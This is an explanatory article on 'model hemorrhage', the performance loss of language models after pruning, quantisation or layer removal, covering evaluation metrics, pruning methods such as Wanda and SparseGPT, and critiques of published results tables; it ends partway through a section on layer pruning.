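# Model hemorrhage: how pruning, quantisation and other changes after training degrade language models

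## What model hemorrhage means and how damage is measured

Model hemorrhage is the loss of performance in a large language model when someone changes its parameters, its architecture or the way it runs. A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It produces an essay or a computer program by repeatedly choosing a piece, appending it and predicting again. Developers train the model at great expense, and training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. People often use an altered copy of the trained model. A company that serves the model, or a hobbyist who downloads it, may store the parameters less precisely, delete some of them or remove whole stages of the computation.

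Ziyang Ma and colleagues at Wuhan University and Nanyang Technological University introduced the term "model hemorrhage" in March 2025 in *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*. They define it as "performance decline caused by parameter alterations and architectural changes". The cases below are all changes to a trained model, or to the software and hardware that run it. Noisy and hostile prompts are out of scope because they don't change the model, as are failures during training because they happen before the model is finished.

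### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The layers multiply the vectors by weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt. The numbers the model computes from a particular input are called activations, and they vary from token to token.

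Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant every earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. In its most basic form, it multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. Some models have many feed-forward blocks per layer, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

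A layer adds its result to the vector that came in:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f(x(l)) is what the layer computes from it. Attention and the feed-forward block each make such an addition in turn, and f stands for the two together. Engineers call the running sum the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this sum, the next layer still receives a vector if one is deleted, but with one term missing, and the model may go on working. When rounding shifts f(x(l)) by a small amount, the error stays in the sum, so every later layer computes from a slightly wrong input. Later layers may enlarge the error or partly cancel it.

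After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### Why people alter finished models

Mostly to save memory. The space that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For a model of 27 billion parameters:

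- at 16 bits, 27 billion × 16 / 8 = 54 gigabytes
- at 4 bits, 27 billion × 4 / 8 = 13.5 gigabytes

The first figure requires a data-centre processor or several ordinary graphics cards, while the second fits on a single 24-gigabyte card with room for activations. Real files are slightly larger because low-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights. One 16-bit factor per 128 weights adds about 0.4 gigabytes here. A smaller model is often faster too, because the processor must fetch weights from memory for every token it generates, which commonly takes longer than the arithmetic. Demand for compressed copies is large. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, note that users have published hundreds of compressed versions of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

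Quantisation is the most common alteration. It stores weights, and sometimes activations, in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Four bits allow sixteen values. Pruning removes weights or sets them to zero. The better methods run a small sample of text through the model to find the weights that contribute least. Weight noise means small random changes to the weights. Faulty hardware can cause it, and researchers also add it to test how much a model tolerates. Architectural change removes or rearranges whole components, such as layers or experts.

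### Measuring how good and how different

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) distinguish capability metrics, which measure how good the altered model is, from distance metrics, which measure how far it has moved from the original. They argue that compression needs distance metrics because a compressed model is meant to replace its original without users noticing. The same model can do well on one kind of metric and poorly on the other.

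Perplexity is a capability metric. It expresses how badly a model predicts a text that somebody has already written:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i) )

N is the number of tokens, and p(i) is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th token. Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average of their logarithms is −1.04, so the perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If an altered copy of the model gives the same four tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the perplexity is still 2.83, although every probability has doubled or halved.

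Dutta and colleagues found that quantisation changed the log-probabilities of individual tokens in a way that looked like symmetric noise around the original values, which averaging removes. When they added similar artificial noise to a model's outputs, perplexity held steady while the generated text got worse. They offer this as an analogy for compression but do not say how exact it is.

Perplexity is also a rough guide to how much a model's internal features have changed. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, a 2026 paper, tracks these features, which are patterns in the activations that an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) identifies. Pruning 16.2% of the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised its perplexity by 6.1%, and its features had a mean correlation of 0.84 with those before pruning. Pruning 17.5% of the weights of Pythia-70M,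 a much smaller research model, raised its perplexity by 13.5%, but its features kept a higher correlation of 0.89.

Accuracy, the share of benchmark questions that a model gets right, is easier to interpret, provided one remembers the chance level. Blind guessing scores 25% on four-option questions and 50% on yes-or-no questions. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, correct for this with

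c = (altered accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70% to 55%, c is 30/45, or 0.67. The model has lost a third of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about a fifth of its raw accuracy.

In the same experiments, Wang and Bagci put each task in four formats: choosing among candidate answers, writing the bare answer, writing it in JSON (a structured data format), and writing it twice inside a template. Under random damage, accuracy fell about eight times as fast in the template format as in the choosing format. At intermediate damage, 83% of the wrong answers in the template format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that a model has lost a fact or only that it no longer writes it in the required format, and an evaluator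 can't tell which from the total score alone.

Total scores also hide answer flips, where a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong answer becomes right after the model is altered. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 2% at most, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which rounded weights to 8 bits and left activations at 16 bits, produced hardly any flips.

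Gains and losses nearly balance, even though on a four-option question every change to a right answer is a loss and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer is a gain. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. A small disturbance swaps two options only if their probabilities are close, and they tend to be closer when the model is wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average margin was 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on the rest. Quantising the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

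At those rates, a model that originally got 60 of 100 questions right loses three of those right answers. Of its 40 wrong answers, 5.3 change, and if one in three of those changes to the correct option, the model gains 1.8 right answers. Accuracy drops by only 1.2 points, although nearly five answers in a hundred have switched between right and wrong. Confidence follows a similar pattern. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) builds on a finding by Proskurina and colleagues that quantisation reduces a model's confidence most on questions where it was already low.

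Do flips matter if the total holds? Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough when the real task closely resembles the benchmark. For open-ended writing they disagree. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marked, compressed models with many flips did worse than their originals. Still, a count of flips treats an improvement and a regression alike. Nikolić and colleagues separate the two with an identity:

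altered score = original score + V × (2f − 1) / N

V is the number of flips, f is the fraction of flips that are improvements, and N is the number of questions. With 20 flips in 200 questions, the score does not change if f is 0.5 and falls by two percentage points if f is 0.4.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, works on the probabilities themselves. For one position in a text it is

KL = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

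where p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, q(v) is the altered model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Evaluators average the result over many positions. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly, so the cancellation that spoils perplexity cannot occur. Its weakness is that a given amount of divergence has no fixed consequence. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original gives them 0.55 and 0.45 and the altered model reverses these, KL is 0.020 and the preferred token changes. If the original gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered model 0.8 and 0.2, KL is higher, at 0.037, and the preference stands.

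Even when averaged over long texts, KL can give the wrong order when models are ranked by how many tokens they change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 altered copies of 19 models and counted the positions at which the most probable token changed, whether or not the new one was better. For a given model and text, the count grew roughly with the square root of KL, because a disturbance of size ε moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε and KL in proportion to ε². But the multiplier differed up to fourfold between models and texts, so a KL of 0.02 on one text and 0.03 on another are not enough to tell which model changed more. Felicio also compared pairs of compression methods across different models and texts, leaving out near-ties. In 11% of these comparisons, the method with the lower KL changed more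 tokens. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, gave the wrong order in only 1%.

KL can reveal a badly damaged copy, but it is no use for ranking lightly damaged ones. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found a rank correlation of −0.72 between KL and the combined benchmark score. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00. A second model, Devstral-Small-2-24B, showed a similar drop, from −0.86 to −0.24, and perplexity did no better than KL. The identity above explains this, because KL closely tracks V, the number of disagreements, but tracks f, their direction, weakly if at all.

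KL calculations can also be inaccurate when two distributions almost coincide, because the usual formulas then subtract nearly equal numbers. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions of PyTorch, the standard software library for this work. For simple distributions in 32-bit arithmetic, over 85% of results were at least 1% wrong when the true value was near 10⁻⁷. At still smaller values, about 30% were negative, which is mathematically impossible for KL. In 16-bit arithmetic, the errors start near 10⁻³. Felicio measured a median KL of about 0.11 after plain rounding to 4 bits, far above either point, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between nearly identical copies of a model.

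### One name for several kinds of change

Ma and colleagues apply the term to much more than pruning and quantisation. It also covers decoding (the rule by which a program picks a token from the probabilities), normalisation (the rescaling of activations between layers), growth in parameter count, the routing of tokens among experts, multimodal data and very long contexts. They group these together because, they say, earlier work on robustness concentrated on disturbed data and deliberate attacks, and nobody had a systematic framework for testing how models withstand changes to their own structure. They also hold that transformers have inherent tolerance thresholds, which govern how severe the loss is across all kinds of modification. They suggest that a common framework could be used to build a "model doctor" that predicts a model's score from its size, architecture and training data and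 flags any model that falls short.

The list includes problems that the definition doesn't cover. A model can overlook a fact in the middle of a long prompt even if nobody has altered it, and developers choose the normalisation method before training. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, models broke down when structured pruning removed about half the weights, when the better unstructured methods removed around 60%, or when quantisation reduced precision to near 3 bits. These thresholds are on three different scales, and the figures don't show a common cause.

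A better case for a single phenomenon comes from the narrower core of damaged weights and removed parts. Wang and Bagci subjected eight models to seven kinds of damage: noise, random zeroing of weights, removal of neurons, removal of layers, two pruning methods (Wanda and SparseGPT) and one quantisation method (GPTQ). They described the outcome with

c = exp( −n × h )

where c is the chance-corrected score, h the strength of the damage and n the fragility of the task. At h = 0.5, a task with n = 1 keeps 61% of its score and a task with n = 2 keeps 37%. If the formula holds with the same n for every kind of damage, the method decides how fast a model declines and has no say in what goes first.

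This largely holds. One fixed set of fragilities per model explained 72–82% of the variance across all seven kinds of damage, compared with 84–91% when each kind had its own set. The order in which tasks failed under compression correlated at 0.875 with the order under random damage to the same model. Felicio similarly found that, at equal KL, nine families of alteration changed the same number of tokens to within about 5.5%.

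The regularity has limits. Under GPTQ, the order in one model was almost uncorrelated with the order in another (median correlation 0.095). On long tasks such as multi-step reasoning and writing code, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their expected place, and Wang and Bagci restrict their conclusions to short answers. Felicio adds that alterations which change the same number of tokens may still differ in how much harm those changes do.

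Evidence about mechanisms suggests that model hemorrhage is not a single phenomenon. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which quantisation fails, and suggests that the second, computation collapse, requires rebuilding parts of the model because compensating for errors is not enough. Model size also has no uniform effect. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually flip fewer answers. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after rounding only the attention components that retrieve information from earlier in the text, a greater share of the damage reached the output in larger models. The two results measure different things and can both be true, but they make it hard to place models on a single scale of robustness. "Model hemorrhage" works best as the name of an outcome, a model's decline after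 it is altered. Many kinds of mild damage cause this decline in a similar way, while severe damage may cause it through separate mechanisms.

Other researchers have been slow to adopt the term. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025), a survey mostly about disturbed inputs, cites Ma and colleagues for the claim that compression causes "information loss cascades", without using the word "hemorrhage". Compression specialists write about "degradation", "damage", "fragility" or "flips". The similar-sounding "model collapse" refers to a different problem. Christ Church, Oxford's *Could machine learning models cause their own collapse?* describes it as the irreversible defects that arise when developers train models indiscriminately on text generated by other models. In the compression literature, "collapse" means that an altered model no longer produces usable output.

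## Pruning Llama-2-7B from 10% to 80% of its weights

Pruning is useful for studying model hemorrhage because an experimenter can remove weights a tenth at a time and see when performance breaks down. Ma and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. At each step they measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Earlier research suggested that much of a network is dispensable. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could match the whole network's performance if trained alone. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) reported that deleting a trained model's smallest weights does almost no harm up to a certain share, beyond which the model's ability to learn new tasks drops sharply.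 Ma and colleagues liken the breakdowns in their own experiments to this turning point. On Llama-2-7B, the turning point depends on the pruning method as well as the model, and the sparsity at which it occurs differs by tens of percentage points between methods.

### How the methods choose weights

A weight W(i,j) connects input j of a layer to output i. Magnitude pruning, the oldest method, scores each weight by its size, |W(i,j)|, and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. The score doesn't depend on the inputs. This is a serious fault in large language models, where a few activations can be about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of those inputs may matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

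Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, corrected for this with a method called Wanda (from "weights and activations"). Its score is

S(i,j) = |W(i,j)| × ‖X(j)‖

where ‖X(j)‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over all the tokens in the calibration data, a small sample of text. Wanda runs the sample through a layer, ranks the weights that feed each output separately, and sets the lowest-scoring share to zero. It then passes the sample through the pruned layer, so that the scores in the next layer reflect the damage so far. Ranking within each output helps. At 50% sparsity on the first LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.26 that way and 7.95 when they ranked weights across a whole layer.

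Suppose an output is y = 0.5 × x1 + 0.2 × x2, where ‖x1‖ is 1 and ‖x2‖ is 10. The magnitude scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so magnitude pruning deletes the second weight. The Wanda scores are 0.5 and 2.0, so Wanda deletes the first. The norm of the resulting error in y is 2.0 for magnitude pruning and 0.5 for Wanda.

SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, introduced a few months before Wanda, also adjusts the weights that remain. It starts from the matrix H = XXᵀ + λI. The diagonal of XXᵀ holds the squared size of each input, the other entries record how far pairs of inputs rise and fall together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Deleting weight m adds a squared error of

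ε(m) = w(m)² / [H⁻¹](m,m)

provided that the other weights change by

δ = −( w(m) / [H⁻¹](m,m) ) × (column m of H⁻¹)

Suppose that in the example x1 tends to rise with x2, and that their products sum to 8 over the sample. If we ignore λ, H has rows (1, 8) and (8, 100). Deleting the first weight without changing the second gives a squared error of 0.25. The adjustment raises the second weight from 0.2 to 0.24, which reduces the error to 0.09 because x2 can partly substitute for x1.

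SparseGPT works through each weight matrix from left to right, choosing which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns. When it deletes a weight, it adjusts only weights to the right of it. All the rows can therefore share the same sequence of inverse matrices, which let Frantar and Alistarh prune models of about 175 billion parameters in under four and a half hours.

Ma and colleagues' summary table gives the SparseGPT score as |W|² divided by the diagonal of XXᵀ + λI, without the inverse. In the example, that formula scores the first weight 0.25 and the second 0.0004, so it would remove the second, which is the more important. Sun and colleagues show that with the inverse, the score is the square of Wanda's when the inputs do not vary together. The error is probably only in the table, because SparseGPT beats Wanda in the experiment and would be unlikely to do so with a reversed score.

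### Where each method breaks

Sun and colleagues give the intact model's perplexity as 5.12. Ma and colleagues obtained the following after pruning, with WikiText-2 as the calibration data:

| Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.17 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| 20% | 5.33 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| 30% | 5.79 | 5.36 | 5.34 |
| 40% | 7.31 | 5.64 | 5.56 |
| 50% | 14.9 | 6.31 | 6.09 |
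| 60% | 3,676 | 9.23 | 7.83 |
| 70% | 52,423 | 57.2 | 15.9 |
| 80% | no valid result | 4,262 | 50.2 |

Magnitude pruning breaks the model between 50% and 60%, and Wanda does so between 60% and 70%. SparseGPT causes no comparably sudden collapse, although its perplexity roughly doubles between 60% and 70% and triples between 70% and 80%. The perplexity of 52,423 is worse than that of uniform guessing, since a model that gave equal probability to every token in Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary would score 32,000.

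Llama-2-7B is also fairly tolerant of magnitude pruning. By contrast, when Sun and colleagues removed the smallest 20% of the weights in OPT-13B, an older Meta model, its perplexity rose from 10 to about 9,000.

Ma and colleagues conclude that Wanda and SparseGPT are stable below 60% sparsity, with minimal loss. That is fair for perplexity up to about 50%, but at that level the model already does much worse on the MMLU exam. Sun and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B this exam with five worked examples before each question. The intact model scored 52.1%. At 50% sparsity it scored 39.3% with Wanda and 38.7% with SparseGPT. Since guessing gives 25%, the model pruned with Wanda had lost nearly half of its accuracy above chance, while its perplexity had risen by only a quarter. On seven easier tests without examples, average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 56.2%.

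Task scores can also show that a pruned model has collapsed when a perplexity of 50 or 100 might still suggest that it retains some ability. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-2-7B and gave it seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests on which guessing would average about 36%. The intact model averaged 60.2%. With 70% of the weights removed, SparseGPT left it at 41.7%, while Wanda (35.3%) and magnitude pruning (33.6%) left it no better than guessing. At 80%, SparseGPT also fell below that level, to 32.5%.

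A model can also lose more of its weights before it breaks down if the pruner trains it along the way. ETAPS, the method developed by Randrianantenaina and colleagues, removes weights in up to 32 stages and trains a small subset of the remaining weights between stages. At 70% sparsity it reached a perplexity of 11.0, compared with 27.8 for SparseGPT in the same study, and at 90% it reached 21.0, compared with 1,369. Much of the gain at 90% comes from pruning in stages, since a single cut with the same training budget gave a perplexity of 34.2.

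Training after pruning also helps. Full fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 6,477 to 31.3 in a model that Wanda had pruned to 90% sparsity. But perplexity recovers much more than ability does. At 90% sparsity, the ETAPS model averaged 38.8% on the seven tests, only about three points better than guessing.

### Two of every four weights

Scattered zeros save little time on an ordinary graphics processor, which multiplies by zero as readily as by anything else. Special software can exploit them at very high sparsity. Many NVIDIA chips also have circuits that skip zeros, but only if two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Engineers call this the 2:4 pattern. The looser 4:8 pattern requires four zeros in every eight. Both remove half the weights, and Ma and colleagues compared them with a free choice of the same number:

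| Method | Free choice | 4:8 | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 14.9 | 16.5 | 54.4 |
| Wanda | 6.31 | 7.67 | 10.5 |
| SparseGPT | 6.09 | 6.83 | 8.11 |

Keeping exactly two of every four neighbouring weights does harm because important weights are not spread evenly. The pattern forces the removal of an important weight from any group that has three, while keeping two weights in groups where none matters. The share of weights removed therefore does not determine the damage, even for a single method on a single model.

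Sun and colleagues found that 2:4 pruning made LLaMA-65B's matrix multiplications about 1.6 times as fast. LLaMA-7B as a whole ran 1.24 times as fast, with latency falling from 312 to 251 milliseconds. A smaller intact model may still be a better choice than a larger pruned one. Llama-2-13B with half its weights freely pruned by Wanda averaged 60.8% on their seven tests, slightly ahead of the intact 7B model's 59.7%. Under the 2:4 pattern, it averaged 55.0%.

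### Removing rows, columns and heads

Structured pruning deletes whole units, so what remains is a smaller ordinary model that needs no special hardware. LLM-Pruner estimates from gradients how much the training loss would rise without a given group of weights, and removes the groups that matter least. SliceGPT deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices. SLEB deletes entire layers. Ma and colleagues' perplexities for Llama-2-7B are below, where "tuned" means that they fine-tuned the model after pruning:

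| Removed | LLM-Pruner | LLM-Pruner, tuned | SliceGPT | SliceGPT, tuned | SLEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 27.5 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 40% | 70.1 | 16.1 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 29.9 |
| 50% | 317 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 106 |
| 60% | – | – | 32.0 | 13.9 | – |
| 70% | – | – | 60.0 | 20.6 | – |
| 80% | – | – | 163 | 35.0 | – |

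From these figures, Ma and colleagues conclude that structured pruning makes a model collapse at around 50%, even with fine-tuning. This fits untuned LLM-Pruner and SLEB, whose perplexity jumps 4.5-fold and 3.5-fold between 40% and 50%. It does not fit fine-tuned SliceGPT, whose perplexity at 50% is 10.2, about twice the intact model's and slightly better than Wanda's under the 2:4 pattern. The damage to SliceGPT is heavy but gradual, with no sudden jump near 50%. Each further 10 percentage points of pruning multiplies its perplexity by between 1.1 and 1.7, and the factor rises slowly up to 80%.

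It is harder to judge how usable the model that scored 10.2 would be, because Ma and colleagues measured only perplexity. SliceGPT also depends unusually heavily on its calibration data. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that SliceGPT's results varied greatly with the choice of data and improved sharply as the sample grew from 128 to 512 examples.

Work on newer models does include task scores, and it is also evidence against a general limit at 50%. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removed half of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 66.5%. Smaller models in the family lost more accuracy. At 20% pruning, the 32-billion-parameter model lost one point and the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.4.

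*Small LLMs* (2026) trained models on 200 billion tokens, pruned them by half and retrained them on another 50 billion. Every pruned model beat a small model trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. Only fine-grained methods, such as Wanda and SparseGPT, produced models that also beat a small model trained from scratch on the full 250 billion. Models pruned with coarser structured methods did no better than that model.

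### The choice of calibration text

Ma and colleagues' main results use WikiText-2 both to choose which weights to remove and to test the model. When they calibrated on the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text, but still tested on WikiText-2, Wanda's perplexity at 70% sparsity rose from 57 to 256. SparseGPT's rose from 15.9 to 29.0 at 70% and from 50 to 271 at 80%. At 50%, the choice of text barely mattered for Wanda, which scored 6.31 with one and 6.58 with the other. Calibration text matters most when the less important weights are already gone and further pruning has to remove important ones.

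Matching the calibration text to the test text may also favour one method over another. Sun and colleagues calibrated on C4, a large collection of web pages, and their starting perplexity for Llama-2-7B agrees with Ma and colleagues' figures. At 60% sparsity they report nearly equal perplexities of 9.71 for Wanda and 9.58 for SparseGPT, where Ma and colleagues have 9.23 and 7.83. At 50%, Wanda is slightly ahead with C4 calibration, at 6.42 to SparseGPT's 6.51. SparseGPT probably gains more from matched text because it adjusts the surviving weights to suit the calibration text, while Wanda uses that text only to rank weights. SparseGPT also needs more calibration text. At 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues got 8.63 from SparseGPT and 6.53 from Wanda with a single sample, but the two were within 0.1 of each other with 128 samples.

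The choice of calibration text can affect perplexity much more than task accuracy. *GRASPrune* (2026) pruned Llama-2-7B with a structured method and varied the calibration text, which was used to rescale the remaining parts of the model. Perplexity on PTB was 14.9 after calibration on PTB and 48.2 after calibration on WikiText-2. Average task accuracy was 58.6% with PTB and 61.4% with WikiText-2. A good part of the calibration effect in perplexity tables therefore comes from a better fit to one style of writing.

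*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) found that scores for judging sentiment and answering school science questions varied considerably with the calibration text, while scores for recognising paraphrases hardly did. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found that calibrating on the task itself does not necessarily give better results on that task than calibrating on general training text. It also found that C4 is a consistent choice but not the best one. For models trained to reason at length, *Think Before You Prune* (2025) got better results by calibrating on the model's own reasoning.

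### Errors in the tables

Ma and colleagues also tested methods beyond the three above. At 10% sparsity, all the methods should score almost the same, but they fall into two groups. Magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT and ADMM score between 5.13 and 5.17, while RIA, DSnoT and OWL, which are variations on the same ideas, score between 5.48 and 5.50. The two groups were probably tested on passages of different lengths, since a model predicts better with more preceding text. In their quantisation tests, which cap the input at about 2,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 at 8 bits, a precision that barely affects its predictions. That is close to the second group's scores. If passage length is the cause, RIA's 86.4 at 70% sparsity is not directly comparable with Wanda's 57.2.

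Several entries look like copying errors. In the PTB table, SparseGPT scores 9.7025 both at 60% sparsity and under the 2:4 pattern, and 7.5999 both at 50% and under 4:8. Matches to four decimal places are very unlikely to be chance. ADMM has identical values for 2:4 and 4:8 in both tables. OWL's perplexity with WikiText-2 calibration falls from 6.07 at 30% to 5.76 at 40%, when it should rise as more weights are removed, so the two numbers were probably swapped. These apparent errors don't affect the broad pattern for magnitude pruning and Wanda, which Sun and colleagues also found, but they make small differences between the better methods too unreliable to quote.

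Other laboratories also report conflicting figures for a single method, ALPS. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports 8.24 on Llama-2-7B at 65% sparsity. Randrianantenaina and colleagues report 9.28 at only 60%, and 18.9 at 70%.

### Newer models

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and models of similar size released since then are more fragile. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, applied Wanda with C4 calibration to three generations of models. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, with average task accuracy in brackets:

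| Model | Intact | 50%, free choice | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.12 (59.7%) | 6.41 (56.2%) | 9.51 (48.8%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 (72.7%) | 9.86 (60.7%) | 25.2 (51.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.85 (72.2%) | 10.6 (58.8%) | 61.5 (43.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.02 (75.1%) | 6.30 (71.0%) | 8.08 (68.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.88 (78.7%) | 5.22 (73.6%) | 6.69 (71.8%) |

At 50% sparsity, perplexity rises by 25% for Llama-2-7B, 61% for Llama-3-8B and 55% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, lose 12 or 13 points of accuracy, compared with 3.5 for Llama-2-7B. Larger models degrade somewhat less under Wanda, and Frantar and Alistarh had found that size also helped in older model families. But size doesn't help with every method. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity raised perplexity to 19 for Qwen2.5-32B and 734 for Qwen2.5-72B.

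Yu and colleagues seem to have combined accuracy results from two test set-ups. Their figures for Llama 2 match Sun and colleagues' to two decimal places, but Yu and colleagues' own correction appears to lift pruned Llama-2-7B above the intact model, to 61.4%. The perplexity gap between the generations is large enough to hold regardless.

After Wanda has chosen which weights to keep, Yu and colleagues' correction uses a fixed formula, with no training, to rescale the remaining weights so that each row and column of a matrix varies about as much as it did before. Under 2:4 pruning, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 61.5 to 9.9 and raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 60.6%. Much of that model's apparent loss of knowledge came from signals being at the wrong strength. However, the same step raised Llama-3-70B's perplexity from 9.4 to 54.0, so it does not help every model.

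Pruning methods that give similar perplexity can score very differently on harder tests. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B at 50% sparsity, SparseGPT and Wanda were within a tenth of a point of perplexity of each other. *SpenseGPT* (2026) removed half of the feed-forward weights of Qwen3-32B and none of the attention weights. The average score across competition mathematics, graduate-level science, instruction following and programming fell from 71.7% to 60.3% with SparseGPT and to 19.0% with Wanda. For Seed-OSS-36B, the average fell from 73.9% to 65.2% with SparseGPT and to 9.9% with Wanda.

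Factual recall also seems to deteriorate early in pruning. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that removing half of Qwen3-8B's weights in a 2:4 pattern cut its MMLU score from 77.4% to 31.4%, close to the level of guessing. Its score on FreebaseQA, a trivia test without multiple-choice options, fell from 50.6% to 0.2%. Removing half the weights did little harm to Llama-2-7B under the better methods, but it can leave these newer models nearly unusable.

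### Fewer invented facts in summaries

Pruning does not make every fault worse. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, had intact and pruned models summarise news articles, contracts and medical trials. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the source document did not support it. At 50% sparsity, the pruned model had a significantly lower risk of hallucination, by automatic measures, in 284 of 300 comparisons. In tests at sparsities from 10% to 50%, the risk fell steadily as sparsity rose.

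Human readers then compared summaries of 100 news articles without knowing which model had written them. They judged that the intact Llama-2-7B hallucinated more in 31 cases and its SparseGPT-pruned version in 14. For Mistral 7B, the counts were 12 for the intact model and 10 for the pruned one.

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some of what a model has memorised, forcing it to rely on the document. Consistent with this, summaries shared more wording with their sources at 50% sparsity, and models hallucinated less where the overlap was greater. But a summary that copies its source has little room to invent anything, so the improvement may come more from copying than from better judgement. Readers also found that the pruned Llama-2-7B left out more important information in 18 cases, against 5 for the intact model, and repeated itself more in 9, against none. The experiment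 stopped at 50% sparsity and excluded two models that pruning had already damaged badly, so it covers only models that could still write a coherent summary.

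## Removing whole layers and experts

Deleting a layer saves computation on any machine, unlike setting scattered weights to zero. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which made it run 1.30 times as fast and cut its memory use from 15.0 to 11.7 gigabytes. Removing layers harms a model's performance much more when it has to write out a calculation or a program than when it takes a multiple-choice test. Early work suggested that the harm was small because pruned models still did well on multiple-choice tests.

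### Why a model can lose a layer

Because of the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the original input and every layer's contribution. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, point out that these contributions are not independent, because each layer takes the sum so far as its input. If they were independent, removing one of many would hardly matter. Removing a layer should therefore do little harm only if that layer barely changed the stream, and should do less harm near the end, where fewer layers process the altered vector.

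Later layers tend to alter the stream less. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the rescaling that most current models apply to each layer's input. The rescaling keeps each layer's contribution roughly the same size while the stream grows with depth, so later contributions are smaller relative to the stream. Their proof covers only untrained models, but they observed the same pattern in trained ones.

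To choose which layers to cut, Gromov and colleagues measure the angle between the vector entering layer l and the vector n layers later:

d = (1/π) × arccos( x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ × ‖x(l+n)‖) )

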